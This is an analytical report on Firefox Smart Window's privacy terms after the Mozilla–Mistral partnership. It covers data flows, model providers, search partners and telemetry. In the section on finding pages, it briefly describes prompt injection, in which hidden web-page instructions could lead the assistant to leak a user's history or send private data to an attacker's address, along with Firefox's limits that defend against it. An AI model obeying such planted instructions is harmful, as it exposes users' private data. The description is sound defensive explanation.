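# Privacy terms of the Mozilla–Mistral partnership for Firefox Smart Window

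## What Mozilla and Mistral announced in September 2026

Firefox Smart Window is an optional type of window in the desktop version of Mozilla's Firefox browser. It works like an ordinary browser window but has a built-in AI assistant that can summarize a long page, compare products across several open tabs, or find something the user read last week. On 16 September 2026, Mozilla and the French company Mistral AI announced a partnership under which a Mistral model would help power the assistant. They promised that Mozilla does not save conversations on its servers by default and that partners such as Mistral agree to keep no data.

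Mozilla introduced the concept of Smart Window in November 2025 under the name AI Window, according to SiliconANGLE's *Firefox updates Smart Window, a new in-browser AI assistant* (2026), and the feature was still in public beta when the partnership began. Linuxiac's *Firefox Smart Window Expands in Beta With Built-In AI Assistant* (2026) describes it as a third window type, alongside the Classic window (normal Firefox) and the Private window, which discards history and cookies when the user closes it. Users must be at least 18, have a Mozilla account, and turn Smart Window on themselves.

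Mozilla Corporation, which makes Firefox, is a subsidiary of the nonprofit Mozilla Foundation. The Japanese news report *「Firefox」がフランス企業のAIモデル「Mistral Small 4」を導入、「Smart Window」で利用可能に* (窓の杜, 2026) describes Mistral as an AI company founded in France in 2023 that has drawn attention as a European alternative to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

A large language model, or model, is the AI system that receives text and writes the assistant's answers. The text it receives is the prompt. In Smart Window, a prompt often holds more than the user typed. Firefox can add browsing context, meaning the titles, addresses and content of web pages, and Memories, which are short statements about the user's interests that Smart Window infers from browsing and chats and stores on the device. Mozilla's *Smart Window Privacy Notice* gives the example of a user who wants to compare five pairs of black sneakers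 viewed the week before. To answer, the assistant can look through page titles and addresses in the browsing history, open the likely pages in the background and put the relevant parts into the prompt. The same steps would apply to a question about a more sensitive subject, such as clinics or divorce lawyers.

The models that Mozilla offers run on servers. A Mozilla server, the Mozilla proxy, passes each prompt to the model provider, which is the company that runs the model. The provider does not have to be the company that made the model. For example, in September 2025 Mozilla released Shake to Summarize, a Firefox feature for iPhones that uses an earlier Mistral model. Mozilla's *Under the hood* describes how its developers compared the candidate models on Vertex AI, a Google cloud service, where Google ran the Mistral model.

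Retention means keeping data after the assistant has answered a request. Under a zero data retention agreement, a provider keeps neither prompts nor answers once the request is finished, except where its terms allow. Mozilla distinguishes chat logs, which are the stored text of conversations, from technical data, which covers other records about a request, such as the response time.

### The two posts of 16 September

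The companies published two posts on the same day, and only one contains the privacy promise. That post, *Mistral x Mozilla*, appears on Mistral AI's website under a joint byline. It gives four reasons why the partnership is important: openly released technology needs a way to reach people, AI should fit local languages and cultures, people should control their dealings with AI, and "sovereign AI" should be available to everyone. The paragraph on control ends with the promise that "conversations aren't saved on Mozilla's servers by default" and that "partners like Mistral agree to zero data retention".

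The half of the statement about Mozilla applies "by default", which leaves room for chats that a user chooses to share. The half about the suppliers has no qualifier, but it reports an agreement between companies, and the post doesn't include the text of that agreement or a list of exceptions.

The post also doesn't specify whose servers run the model for Firefox. The phrase "partners like Mistral" suggests that Mistral runs it, but anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model, Mistral Small 4. Mistral released it in March 2026 under Apache 2.0, a permissive open-source license (Mistral AI, *Introducing Mistral Small 4*, 2026).

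Mozilla's own post on its company blog, *Mozilla and Mistral*, is about competition. Mozilla warns that a handful of companies could come to control the browser, the search engine and the AI model together, and it presents the pairing of an independent browser with a European AI company as an alternative. It says it chose Mistral Small 4 after evaluating the model's performance in Smart Window, including how well it handles several languages. The post mentions privacy once, in a quotation from Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, who lists it alongside control and choice. It has no retention terms, but it links to the joint post, which contains a promise about stored conversations.

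### The models and the countries

The two posts also describe the product change differently. The joint post describes Smart Window as "now powered by Mistral models", which sounds as if Mistral had taken over the assistant, but the same paragraph later describes Mistral as helping to power it. Mozilla's post describes Mistral Small 4 as a new model for users in the US and Canada, who can still choose "from a multitude of other AI models".

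Mozilla's account is closer to the truth, though "multitude" is generous. Before Mistral arrived, Smart Window offered three models, which Mozilla labeled by how they behave. An earlier version of Mozilla's *Model choices in Smart Window*, an article on its support site, lists them:

- "Fast" was Google's gemini-2.5-flash-lite, for quick and short answers.
- "Flexible" was Qwen3-235B from the Chinese company Alibaba, for a mix of simple and complex tasks.
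- "Personalized" was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, for answers that draw more often on what Smart Window has inferred about the user.

A reviewer for the Linux news site It's FOSS found the same three options during a test in May 2026. The reviewer accidentally picked the personalized one without noticing that its model came from OpenAI.

Mozilla then revised the support article to cover Mistral, according to a ticket in its public bug tracker, *Update "Model choices in Smart Window" sumo article for Fx155*. Rudra (2026), in *Bonjour! Firefox Smart Window Users Now Get to Use a French AI*, reports that Mistral Small 4 replaced OpenAI's model as the "Personalized" option. Rudra also calls Mistral an additional pick and writes that the other models remain available, which cannot be true of the OpenAI model it replaced. Linuxiac still counted three models on 24 September, eight days after the announcement,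 which supports the replacement. The line-up since September has therefore been Google's Gemini, Alibaba's Qwen and Mistral Small 4. Mozilla reserves the right to add or remove models at any time.

As a fourth option, technically minded users can enter a custom endpoint, the address of a model they choose, running on a remote service or on their own computer. Mozilla's arrangements with its partners do not cover this option.

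The change affects privacy less than the headline suggests. When a user in Paris selects "Fast", their prompts go to a Google model, and Mistral's agreement doesn't apply to them. Mozilla says in its support article that the choice of model makes no difference because every model on its list follows the same data handling standards. It already held that position when the list consisted of Google, Alibaba and OpenAI models.

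Firefox users can also reach Mistral's chatbot, Le Chat, outside Smart Window, through the browser's sidebar for outside chatbots. Mozilla's *AI on your terms* lists it among the sidebar's choices, along with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. Mozilla tells sidebar users to review each provider's policies before they start. The promise of 16 September applies to Smart Window, so people who use Le Chat in the sidebar should not rely on it.

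The beta had opened in France with Firefox 155 on 1 September, two weeks before the announcement. Sneddon (2026), in *Firefox 155 brings Smart Window to US, fixes Linux sleep bug*, reported that day that it was available in the United States, Canada and France. Mozilla had a French translation of the revised support article ready by 10 August, according to Mozilla's ticket. "North America" in the joint post refers to the United States and Canada.

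The joint post also has the United Kingdom and Germany following "later this year". Mozilla's own post is vaguer and speaks only of further European expansion. Neither launch appears to have happened by late November:

- On 24 September Linuxiac reported that users outside the three countries could only join a waitlist.
- Mozilla's *See what's next for Firefox*, a roadmap last updated on 7 October, lists several Smart Window features, among them help with filling in forms and alerts when a web page changes, but no new country.
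- A Russian summary of the release of 25 November, *Firefox 161* (2026), reports that Firefox's weather widget reached Russia, Hong Kong, Iraq and Greenland. Its general list of changes has nothing about Smart Window in Britain or Germany.

This evidence is only the absence of a mention, and Mozilla can switch on a feature for a country without a new release. Still, it would be odd to leave out a launch in two of Europe's largest markets.

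### Which documents set the terms

The binding privacy terms are in the documents a user accepts when turning on Smart Window, not in the announcement. These are its Privacy Notice and Mozilla's *Smart Window Terms of Use* (2026), dated 21 April. The user has already accepted four other documents, which are the terms of use and privacy notices for Firefox and for Mozilla accounts. Mozilla applies all six together, and the two Smart Window documents prevail if there is a conflict.

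Mozilla repeats the rule in the Smart Window Privacy Notice, which overrides the general *Firefox Privacy Notice* wherever the two are inconsistent about Smart Window data. The general notice also refers Smart Window users to the separate rules. Smart Window does not run AI models on the user's own device unless the user connects a local model, but a reader could easily assume that it does, because the general notice describes small on-device models for tasks such as translating web pages.

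Mozilla does not say whether the Smart Window Privacy Notice or the Smart Window Terms takes precedence. The notice is more relevant to questions about stored data because it describes what Mozilla does with data. The Terms mainly cover age limits, permitted use and rights in the text. Under the Terms, users grant Mozilla a "perpetual, irrevocable, worldwide license" to use, adapt and share what they put into the assistant, but only as necessary to answer the query. This permission does not show that Mozilla keeps the text. A matching license covers the assistant's answers for the broader purpose of continuing to provide Smart Window.

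Mozilla's support articles rank below these documents, followed by the product page and then the announcements. None of them is on the list of documents that users accept. Their order is a matter of judgment, but the support articles should come first because they cover the partners. The Privacy Notice names no model provider and refers readers elsewhere for those details. The product page and the announcements exist to attract users.

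Mozilla can change the Privacy Notice by posting a new version with a new effective date. For substantive changes, it also promises to tell users more prominently, for example through a browser notification.

### The storage promise in each document

Mozilla has described how it handles conversations in at least six places, each worded slightly differently. Besides the documents above, these include two more support articles, *Get started with Smart Window* and *Is Smart Window safe and private*, and the product page, *Built for getting stuff done*. The table lists them from most to least authoritative.

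| Document | Date | Whose storage | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla's Privacy Notice | accompanies the Terms of 21 April 2026 | Mozilla | "never retains chat logs without your permission" |
| Mozilla's article on model choices | version from before Mistral joined | providers and model makers | "not saved or kept after that" |
| Mozilla's *Get started* article | undated | Mozilla and providers | "not stored by Mozilla or by AI model providers" |
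| Mozilla's safety article | undated | not specified | no storage for training or human review "unless you opt in" |
| Mozilla's product page | same wording in a copy from May 2026 | Mozilla | "doesn't keep your chat transcripts" |
| Mistral AI's joint post | 16 September 2026 | Mozilla | "aren't saved on Mozilla's servers by default" |
| Mistral AI's joint post | 16 September 2026 | Mistral and other partners | "agree to zero data retention" |

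"Without your permission", "unless you opt in" and "by default" all allow for the same kind of exception, in which a user agrees to share conversations. The product page omits this exception and says that Mozilla doesn't keep transcripts. Because the Privacy Notice prevails, the exception applies. The difference doesn't affect users who have never agreed to share a chat.

The half of the September promise that concerns Mistral does not appear in the Privacy Notice, the document with the most authority. In the notice, Mozilla explains that it forwards each prompt to a third-party model, that the provider sees a Mozilla network address instead of the user's, and that the request contains only what the task needs. Mozilla does not state there how long the provider may keep the prompt. That commitment appears in the support articles and the joint post, which users never formally accept.

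Two of Mozilla's simpler statements are also easy to misread. In the question-and-answer part of its article on model choices, Mozilla begins its answer to whether conversation history goes to the model providers with "No". The explanation that follows is about storage, and it allows that a provider may briefly process the conversation to generate a response. The provider therefore does receive the text, and Mozilla denies only that the text stays there. On the product page, Mozilla says that chat content is "only shared when you choose". That is true only if asking the assistant a question counts as choosing to share, since every chat prompt sent to one of Mozilla's listed models leaves the device.

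Most of this was in place by the spring of 2026. The Terms of 21 April already refer to an accompanying privacy notice, and the It's FOSS reviewer had to accept both documents during setup in May. Mozilla was using the sentence about chat transcripts on its website that same month. The statement that providers keep nothing is harder to date, but it appears in the version of the support article that still lists OpenAI's model, so it is older than the arrangement with Mistral in Smart Window. In another support article, *Memories in Smart Window*, Mozilla similarly commits to storing and logging nothing beyond what the request requires when its servers process browsing data to create Memories.

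The September announcement added Mistral as a Smart Window supplier under the privacy terms that Mozilla already applied to models from Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. The Privacy Notice names none of these companies, so Mozilla could swap one for another without rewriting it. The new element was the two companies' public statement that Mistral had agreed to zero data retention.

### How the press reported it

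Coverage of the storage promise was uneven. On the day of the announcement, Sudhanshu K (2026) repeated the companies' own adjectives in the headline of *Mistral AI has partnered with Mozilla to bring Firefox Smart Window*, which included the phrase "private, multilingual AI". In France, *La startup française Mistral AI et Mozilla annoncent un nouveau partenariat*, on the developer site Developpez.com, put confidentiality near the top, followed immediately by the point that Mozilla's servers do not store conversations. 窓の杜 stressed independence from the big technology companies in its headline. Rudra covered the languages, the countries and the change of models, but left out the storage promise.

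Linuxiac reported on 24 September that Mozilla does not retain chat transcripts, train models on conversations or sell user data, but it left out the words "by default". The omission probably began with Mozilla. Linuxiac was summarizing a new Mozilla overview of the three window types, and its sentence follows the product page almost item by item, including the missing qualifier. Linuxiac was more exact than the product page in saying that Smart Window shares chat content when the chosen model requires it.

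## How a question travels from Firefox to the model

Mozilla's Privacy Notice describes how a question travels from the browser to the model and back, with examples such as "what were the ingredients of that chicken pasta recipe I saw yesterday?" Firefox is open source, so anyone can read the code that handles such a question. The code shows much of what the notice leaves out, and in a few places it sends more data off the device than a reader of the notice would expect.

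### Chat or search

The user types the question into the Smart Bar, a single box for web addresses, searches and questions. A small AI model on the device then classifies it. The notice lists two categories, chat and search. In a reply on its community forum, Mozilla lists a third, navigation, for input that is just a web address, and says the user can override the classification.

The classifier is one of several small models that run on the device, unlike the models that write the answers. Mozilla recommends at least 4 GB of available memory for them. On a computer with less, Smart Window still works, but it doesn't use Memories to personalize answers and may be worse at searching the history.

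Text classified as a search goes to the user's search engine, while text classified as a chat goes to Mozilla and a model provider. A misclassification therefore sends the text to a company the user did not have in mind. The pasta question should be easy to classify, because no search engine has a record of what the user read yesterday.

### Finding the recipe

Going by the notice, Firefox finds the relevant pages first and sends the prompt afterwards, which suggests that only the useful page leaves the device. Mozilla's source code, in a copy from before the assistant's web search changed in August 2026, shows more back-and-forth. The model has a set of tools, which are functions it can ask Firefox to run. They include searching the history, listing open tabs, reading pages and retrieving Memories. The pasta question would go roughly like this:

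1. Firefox sends the question to the model through the Mozilla proxy.
2. The model responds with a request to search the history, using a phrase such as "chicken pasta" and yesterday's date.
3. Firefox runs the search on the device and sends back up to 15 results.
4. The model picks the likely recipe and requests the text of that page.
5. Firefox takes the text from an open tab if there is one, and otherwise loads the page invisibly in the background. It removes menus and other clutter and sends about 10,000 characters.
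6. The model writes the list of ingredients, and Firefox displays it.

The main privacy concern is the third step, where the provider receives the titles and addresses of up to 15 pages, although only one of them has the recipe. If the search phrase is something like "chicken pasta", the others will mostly be recipes too. But the search phrase is optional. If someone asks "what was I reading last night?", Firefox can filter the history by time alone, and the results could then include any page the user visited in that period, such as a job application or an article about a medical test.

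Mozilla set the limit of 15 to reduce the risk of leaks. Without it, according to a comment in the code, instructions hidden in a web page's text could manipulate the model into leaking a user's entire history, an attack called prompt injection. Developers need a security review to change the limit, which also applies to open tabs. Firefox also withholds anything that is not an ordinary web address, such as a file on the computer, and the assistant cannot access Private windows.

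Mozilla's *Get started* article lists what the assistant can access: the current page, open tabs that the user references, and history that the user explicitly asks about. The code allows broader access, since the model can request the titles and addresses of up to 15 tabs open in Smart Windows even if the user has referenced none of them. Later in the article, Mozilla says that the assistant can see recent and open tabs, which matches the code. In the sidebar, the assistant automatically uses the current page as context.

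According to a comment in the code, Firefox loads pages in the background with the user's credentials, so it gets the logged-in version of any site the user is signed in to. The text it extracts from an order history or a patient portal could therefore contain the user's name, address or test results.

Once a chat contains both private data and text from the web, Firefox will load further pages only if they are already open in a tab or the user has mentioned them. This defends against prompt injection, in which a malicious page could contain instructions for the model to open an address with the user's private data in it, sending the data to the address's owner. The rule doesn't reduce the data that the model provider receives.

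Users can keep a page out of these searches by deleting it from their history or bookmarks, or by closing the tab when the assistant is searching only open tabs.

### Memories and location

The assistant can also add stored Memories to the prompt if they seem relevant. For example, if Smart Window has inferred that the user is vegan, the provider may receive this information along with a question about dinner. Smart Window lists the Memories it used with each answer, and the user can run the question again without them. By then the provider has already received them, so a user who wants to withhold Memories has to block them for that chat before asking.

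Similarly, when a question appears to involve a place, the assistant may infer the user's location and use it to personalize the prompt. Mozilla does not specify in the notice how it infers the location or how precise the result is, which matters because a neighborhood would reveal much more about the user than a country would.

### The Mozilla proxy

The Mozilla proxy runs software called MLPA. Mozilla gives the full name, Mozilla LLM Proxy Auth, in its iPhone source code. Related Mozilla code connects the iPhone app through MLPA to LiteLLM, an open-source gateway that gives programs a common way to reach models from many companies. According to a copy of Mozilla's README for the project, hosted outside Mozilla's own site, MLPA authenticates requests and passes them through LiteLLM "to enact budgets and per-user management".

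In the desktop code that connects Smart Window to the proxy, Firefox requests an access token from the user's Mozilla account, with permission to use Smart Window and read the account's profile ID. If the proxy rejects the token, Firefox discards it, gets a new one and tries once more. The proxy also rejects requests when the user has used up their budget, when too many requests arrive at once, or when a service further along the chain has reached its own limit. Mozilla sets a daily quota for each user, partly because of the cost of hosting and running the models, and resets it at midnight Eastern Time.

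This explains why Smart Window requires a Mozilla account. It also means that Mozilla can link every request to an account while handling the request, and that Mozilla needs some kind of running total per user to enforce a budget.

Mozilla forwards the prompt under its own IP address, which hides the user from the provider. Mozilla's server still receives the user's IP address, account ID and the full text together, so Mozilla sees more of each request than any of its partners. Its handling of the data therefore matters at least as much as theirs.

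### Who runs the models

Mozilla does not make clear which company receives the prompt next. The pre-Mistral version of the article on model choices lists a "model maker" for each model but no host. In another forum reply, Mozilla describes the models only as "cloud-based".

The "Fast" option almost certainly runs on Google's infrastructure, because it uses Gemini, which Google doesn't release for others to download. Mistral Small 4 and Alibaba's Qwen are available for download, so their makers, a cloud company, or Mozilla itself on rented machines could be running them.

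The README's setup instructions call for a service account for Vertex AI, where Google ran the Mistral model that Mozilla tested for Shake to Summarize. Google could therefore be running Mistral Small 4 for Smart Window too. But the README doesn't connect Vertex AI with any particular model, and setup instructions for developers are weak evidence of what Mozilla uses for the public.

The joint post with Mistral AI, however, suggests that Mistral is more likely to host the model itself, since a company has little reason to agree to zero data retention unless it receives data. This is an inference from one sentence in an announcement. If Google is the host, Google's retention terms are the ones that matter.

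There is no good reason to trust a model's answer about where it is running. It cannot observe whose computer it is on, so it produces a plausible answer from its training data and instructions. The Linux news site OMG! Ubuntu tried asking during a test of the Firefox 149 beta. Qwen's answer was Alibaba Cloud, and the answer from OpenAI's model was OpenAI's servers. Gemini's answer was only that Google had trained it. The reviewer wondered whether to trust these answers. Mozilla's instructions for Qwen also cover its identity, telling it to introduce itself as Smart Window and, if asked, to say that Qwen powers it.

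The reviewer also argued that Mozilla could not afford to run large models on its own machines at this scale. That is probably right, but the host could still be either the model's maker or a cloud company.

A user in France might choose Mistral's model so that their questions stay in Europe. Neither the notice nor the joint post promises that they will, although the post refers to "sovereign AI".

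### Questions that need the web

The pasta recipe is in the user's history, so the model can answer from the text of the page. If the user then asks whether the manufacturer has recalled the brand of pasta in the recipe, the answer requires current information. Mozilla says in the notice that it sends a query to its "search index partner" in such cases.

The search partner is Exa, which provides web search for AI products. The notice doesn't name it, but Mozilla's *Firefox and Exa* does, and Exa (2026) announced on 17 August that it was powering Smart Window from that day. In a customer case study, Exa says that any search partner had to commit to zero data retention for queries.

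Before August, the assistant used the browser's default search engine. It loaded the results page in the user's tab and read up to 15,000 characters of it. OMG! Ubuntu's reviewer saw it do this with Google. The search engine received the query and the user's IP address directly from the browser.

Mozilla's newer code sends a query to Exa instead, which returns a list of pages with short excerpts. A model reads the list and can have Firefox open up to three of the pages, with a 15-second limit for each. The model then outputs an answer, a judgment of whether the results were sufficient, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. If the answer is inadequate, the assistant can fall back on an ordinary Google search.

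It is not entirely clear how the query reaches Exa. According to the notice, Mozilla makes the call. Exa writes that Firefox calls its service, while *Mozilla is bringing AI to Firefox*, in Fast Company Middle East, describes the AI model as sending the query. The code passes the query to a separate search module, and the file doesn't show the route from there. The query most likely goes through a Mozilla server, since the notice is the binding document and Exa may be using "Firefox" loosely. If so, Exa would see Mozilla's IP address, which would make the new arrangement more private than the old one.

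Mozilla also promises in the notice that the request to the search partner contains no personal identifiers that link the query to the user. The code partly supports this. Firefox gives the search module only the query and a maximum number of results, not Memories or page text. But the assistant may rewrite the query, and at this point the code checks only that it is not empty. If the model adds the user's town or employer to get better results, Exa receives that too.

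According to comments in the code, a "pinned" model writes the answer from the search results. This suggests that Mozilla fixes the model for web questions regardless of the user's selection, although the model's name does not appear in the file. A user who selected Mistral Small 4 may therefore be sending web questions, and any context the assistant attaches to them, to a second model from a different company.

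Firefox itself opens the result pages, so each website also gets a visit from the user's own connection. The code labels these visits as anonymous, which probably means Firefox leaves out the user's cookies, unlike when it reopens a page from the history.

### Searches that go to the user's search engine

In a search hand-off, the query goes to the user's search provider and bypasses the Mozilla proxy. The provider's own privacy notice then applies. This happens when the classifier treats the input as a search, when the assistant cannot give a satisfactory answer, or when the user asks for a broader web search. Comments in the newer code refer to this as a Google hand-off. Google has long paid Mozilla to be Firefox's default search engine.

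The search provider may learn more than the user typed. The notice allows Mozilla to tailor the query using Memories, browsing context or the chat so far. A search for "restaurants open tonight" could become a search for vegan restaurants if Smart Window has inferred that the user is vegan. Google would then receive a Memory that Firefox stores on the device, along with the user's IP address and possibly their Google login. Mozilla's zero-retention agreements with Exa and the model providers don't cover what Google does with this information.

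### Custom endpoints

Users who connect their own model also bypass the proxy. Mozilla's *Custom Models in Smart Window* explains how to connect a remote service, using OpenRouter as the example, or a program such as Ollama or Lemonade Server that runs a model on the user's own computer.

The two versions differ greatly in privacy. With OpenRouter, Firefox connects directly to the service, so OpenRouter receives the user's IP address. The user also needs an API key, a code that ties each request to their OpenRouter account. OpenRouter offers models from many companies, so another company may also receive the prompt. The remote service's terms apply. In most respects, this is less private than using a model on Mozilla's list, unless the user chooses a service with better terms.

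With a local model, the prompt goes to an address on the same computer, and no outside company receives it. This is the strongest protection available in Smart Window, but web searches and the page loads when Firefox reopens a site still leave the device.

The drawback of a local model is lower quality. The local models in Mozilla's examples have about three or four billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Rudra says Mistral Small 4 has 119 billion, around thirty times as many, which makes it too large to run on most home computers. Mozilla also warns that Smart Window may not work as expected with a custom model.

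### Page monitoring in Firefox 159

Firefox 159, released in October 2026, added a feature that may create a new flow of data. Schäfer's *Mozilla Firefox 159* explains that users can type "/watch" in the chat and describe a change they are waiting for, such as a lower price or a product coming back into stock. Firefox monitors the page and sends a desktop notification when it detects the change. Mozilla is introducing the feature gradually.

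How much extra data this shares depends on where the checking happens, which Schäfer's report doesn't cover. Firefox might reload the page and compare prices on the device. The website would then receive repeated visits, but nothing new would go to Mozilla or a model provider. Or a model on a server might read the page each time to check for the change. Page content would then leave the device repeatedly, perhaps for weeks, without the user typing anything after the first command.

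A model is probably involved at some stage, because users describe the change in their own words. But the model might run only once, to turn the request into a rule that Firefox can check by itself.

Mozilla's Privacy Notice focuses on questions that users submit to the assistant and doesn't describe scheduled checks. It allows for temporary experimental features that process additional browsing data, and Mozilla promises to give notice if an experiment materially changes how it handles information. Until Mozilla documents scheduled checks, it would be sensible not to use them on pages that require a login.

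Schäfer also reports a change to the separate chatbot sidebar. When a user asks a sidebar chatbot to summarize a page, Firefox now sends the page's address instead of its text, to avoid cutting off long pages. The chatbot company therefore gets less text from the browser and presumably has to fetch the page itself. The change doesn't affect Smart Window.

### What each party receives

The table shows what data each party can receive, depending on the question. The entries on IP addresses and account identity for the model provider and Exa are based on Mozilla's own statements.

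| Recipient | IP address | Account identity | Question | Page content | Memories | Location |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mozilla proxy | User's | Mozilla account ID | In full | Titles, addresses and text used for the task | Those judged relevant | If inferred |
| Model provider | Mozilla's | None | In full | Same as the proxy | Same as the proxy | If inferred |
| Exa | Probably Mozilla's | None | As a search query | Only what the query contains | Only what the query contains | Only what the query contains |
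| Website opened in the background | User's | Site login, for pages from the history | No | Its own page | No | What the IP address suggests |
| Search engine after a hand-off | User's | Login with that engine, if any | As a search query, possibly tailored | May shape the query | May shape the query | What the IP address or query suggests |
| Remote custom endpoint | User's | Owner of the API key | In full | Text used for the task | Those judged relevant | If inferred |

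### Can the provider identify the user?

In its safety article, Mozilla says the proxy hides the user's IP address and any unique browser or computer identifier from the AI service, so the service "cannot directly identify you or your location".

The statements about the IP address and the identifier are credible, because a proxy of this kind normally hides both. The conclusion is true only if "directly" means "from the connection", because the provider also receives the text, which can identify people. A user who asks for help with a cover letter often includes a name, an employer and a phone number. Someone who asks for a summary of an open email sends the names in it, including those of people who have never used Smart Window. Mozilla says in the notice that each request includes only the information needed for the task, but in these cases that information includes personal details.

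Mozilla's safety article says that the provider cannot directly identify the user's location, but the notice allows the assistant to infer that location and use it to personalize the prompt. Both can be true if the inferred location is only a city or region, though the provider may still receive the user's approximate location.

Memories could let a provider recognize prompts from the same person, even without an account ID. One Memory, such as an interest in vegan food, fits millions of people, but a combination of five or six could be distinctive enough to link the prompts. To do this on any significant scale, the provider would have to keep the prompts and compare them, which a zero data retention agreement is supposed to prevent.

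Most questions will not identify anyone. The provider that receives the pasta question learns that some Firefox user looked at a chicken recipe yesterday, and it also sees the titles of some other pages. The risk is mostly in letters, emails, medical questions and pages behind a login, where the proxy protects the user least and the user depends most on the provider deleting the text.

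## What Mozilla stores and what stays on the device

Mozilla says it does not save conversations, meaning that it does not keep them on its own servers. The saved copy is on the user's computer. Mozilla's servers have the full text while they handle a request and should keep none of it afterwards, except for chats that users choose to share. Mozilla also keeps records of how people use the assistant.

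### Chats on the device

Firefox saves Smart Window chats automatically. Users can reopen them from the bottom of the New Tab page or the application menu, and delete them at any time. Mozilla says that chats and Memories, like browsing history, are visible only to the user unless other people use the same device.

That exception will matter more to many users than anything stored on a server. Someone who asks about divorce lawyers on a family laptop has more to fear from a spouse opening the list of chats than from Mozilla or Mistral. Mozilla doesn't explain in the support article whether clearing the browsing history also removes chats, so deleting the chat itself is safer.

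Firefox does not sync chats between devices, so a user who loses the computer probably loses the chats too. Mozilla chose this and could change it. According to *Data Collection*, Mozilla's rules for people who work on Firefox, the browser already syncs bookmarks, history and passwords with end-to-end encryption, which lets Mozilla store them without being able to read them. It could presumably do the same for chats.

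The only copy of a conversation is kept on the device, and neither Mozilla nor the provider is supposed to remember it. Mozilla explains in a forum reply that Firefox therefore has to resend all the earlier messages with each new question. If the first message mentions a test result, that result leaves the device again with every later message in the chat. Pressing "New chat" stops this. Deleting a chat removes the saved copy but can't take back text that Firefox has already sent.

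### While Mozilla handles a request

Mozilla's access to the full text of prompts is unusual for Firefox. Mozilla says in its data collection rules that, by longstanding principle, even Mozilla should not be able to learn which sites people visit or what they do there. When a feature has to send sensitive data, Mozilla wants a technical guarantee that outsiders can check in the source code, so nobody has to rely on a promise about retention.

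Smart Window does rely on such a promise. When a user asks for a page summary, the page's text reaches Mozilla, and the user has to trust Mozilla to discard it. The rules allow exceptions for specific opt-in consent and explicit user actions, and Smart Window presumably falls under one or both. They also require developers to review any connection to a Mozilla server as if Mozilla might keep the data, even when it doesn't.

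### What the Privacy Notice allows Mozilla to process

On the product page, Mozilla says it processes "limited technical information" to keep Smart Window running reliably. But under the Mozilla Privacy Notice, it may process technical data, location, settings, unique identifiers, system performance data, interaction data, browsing data and content to maintain and improve the feature.

The notice takes its definitions from the general Firefox notice. Technical data means details of the device and its connection, such as the operating system and IP address. Interaction data covers how people use Firefox, such as how often they click on something. Unique identifiers include the client ID, a code for one installation of Firefox.

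"Location" means a country, region or city inferred from the IP address. Precise location is a separate category that isn't on the Smart Window list. If the assistant uses this definition when it personalizes prompts, the provider learns at most the user's city.

Browsing data and content seem to conflict with the storage promise, since browsing data can include the addresses of specific pages. These categories probably cover chat logs and browsing data that users share to help Mozilla fix or improve Smart Window, which the notice makes subject to consent. But the notice's table lists the categories together without matching each one to a purpose. A stricter notice would specify that Mozilla collects browsing data and content only when a user submits them.

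### What Firefox reports about each chat

Firefox's source code gives a clearer picture. It includes definitions of the telemetry for Smart Window, which is the data that Firefox sends to Mozilla about how people use the feature and how well it works. In a version from April 2026, Mozilla defines several dozen events, including these:

| Event | What Firefox records | What has no field |
|---|---|---|
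| User sends a message | Model, number of tokens, number of Memories and selected tabs | Text of the message |
| User runs a search | Search engine, length of the search in characters | Search terms |
| Firefox reads a page for the assistant | Number of characters read, time taken | Address and text of the page |
| Model responds | Delay before processing starts, total time, number of tokens, any error code | Text of the answer |
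| User reopens an old chat | Number of messages, minutes since the chat ended | Subject of the chat |
| User deletes all Memories | The click on "Delete all" | Text of the Memories |

For the question about yesterday's pasta recipe, Mozilla would learn that someone asked a short question from a full-page chat, that the assistant used one Memory and read 10,000 characters of a page, and that the answer took, say, three seconds. It would not learn that the question was about pasta. The definitions therefore support the claim that Mozilla doesn't collect chat text through ordinary telemetry, but they don't cover everything Mozilla's server might record by itself.

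The telemetry also covers people who connect their own model. Firefox reports their choice as "custom-model", without the model's address. A local model keeps the conversation away from Mozilla, but Mozilla can still learn that the user has one.

### Whether the records identify the user

Most chat events carry a unique conversation ID, so Mozilla can tell which events belong to the same chat. No Smart Window field contains a name, email address or account ID. One event records whether the user is signed in, but only as a yes or no.

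However, ordinary Firefox telemetry also carries the client ID, and nothing in the definitions exempts Smart Window. Mozilla can therefore probably see, for example, that one copy of Firefox had 40 chats last month, mostly late at night and mostly with Mistral's model. Mozilla says in its rules that it tries to make client IDs hard to connect with identifiable data, but concedes that "this is not a strong guarantee", so it generally limits ordinary telemetry to low-sensitivity data.

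Firefox gives each model request an ID, which Mozilla describes as a way to "cross reference with backend telemetry", meaning records made on the server. The server can identify which Mozilla account sent the request. If its records include both the account and the request ID, Mozilla could match a client ID to an account, and the account to an email address. The browser's definitions don't show what the server records, so they don't settle whether Mozilla can do this. Even if it can, it would have a named person's usage statistics, not their conversations.

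### How long Mozilla keeps the records

Nearly all of these definitions include the line "expires: never", which means Firefox will keep collecting the measurement until a developer removes it. The line doesn't set how long Mozilla keeps the results.

Mozilla gives no retention period specifically for Smart Window telemetry. Mozilla says in its general notice that it usually keeps personal data for no more than 25 months, and that the standard period for interaction data is 90 days. The source code classifies all Smart Window events as interaction data, so 90 days is the best estimate. Mozilla may keep de-identified or aggregated data for longer.

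Firefox sends this telemetry by default. Users can stop it by unchecking "Allow Firefox to send technical and interaction data to Mozilla" in the settings. *Manage technical and interaction data collection settings in Firefox* says that Mozilla also treats this as a request to delete the data it has already collected, and will delete it within 30 days. The general notice also promises deletion within 30 days, but not for interaction data, which Mozilla deletes when the 90 days are over. The notice is the binding document, so interaction data may take up to 90 days to be deleted after a user opts out.

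### Accounts and daily limits

Turning off telemetry can't remove every record, because Mozilla still needs a running total of each account's use to enforce the daily limit. Mozilla's setup instructions for the proxy include PostgreSQL, a database program that could hold this total, but they don't specify what it stores.

Mozilla can keep a running total of tokens without breaking its promise about conversations, since counting tokens doesn't require keeping the text. If it used the total only to enforce daily limits, it could delete the figure each night when the limit resets. It might want older figures for other reasons, such as planning costs or spotting abuse. Neither Smart Window document gives a retention period for these totals, which leaves only the general ceiling of 25 months.

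These are the least anonymous records in the system, because a Mozilla account comes with contact details. Mozilla requires valid legal process before it discloses a user's data to a government. If a court ordered it to hand over someone's Smart Window chats, it should have no text to give unless it had started saving chats or could identify one the user had shared. It could still have the user's account details and usage figures.

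The Terms also make users responsible for everything that happens in Smart Window under their account and forbid illegal or abusive uses. Without chat logs, Mozilla would find it hard to investigate a complaint.

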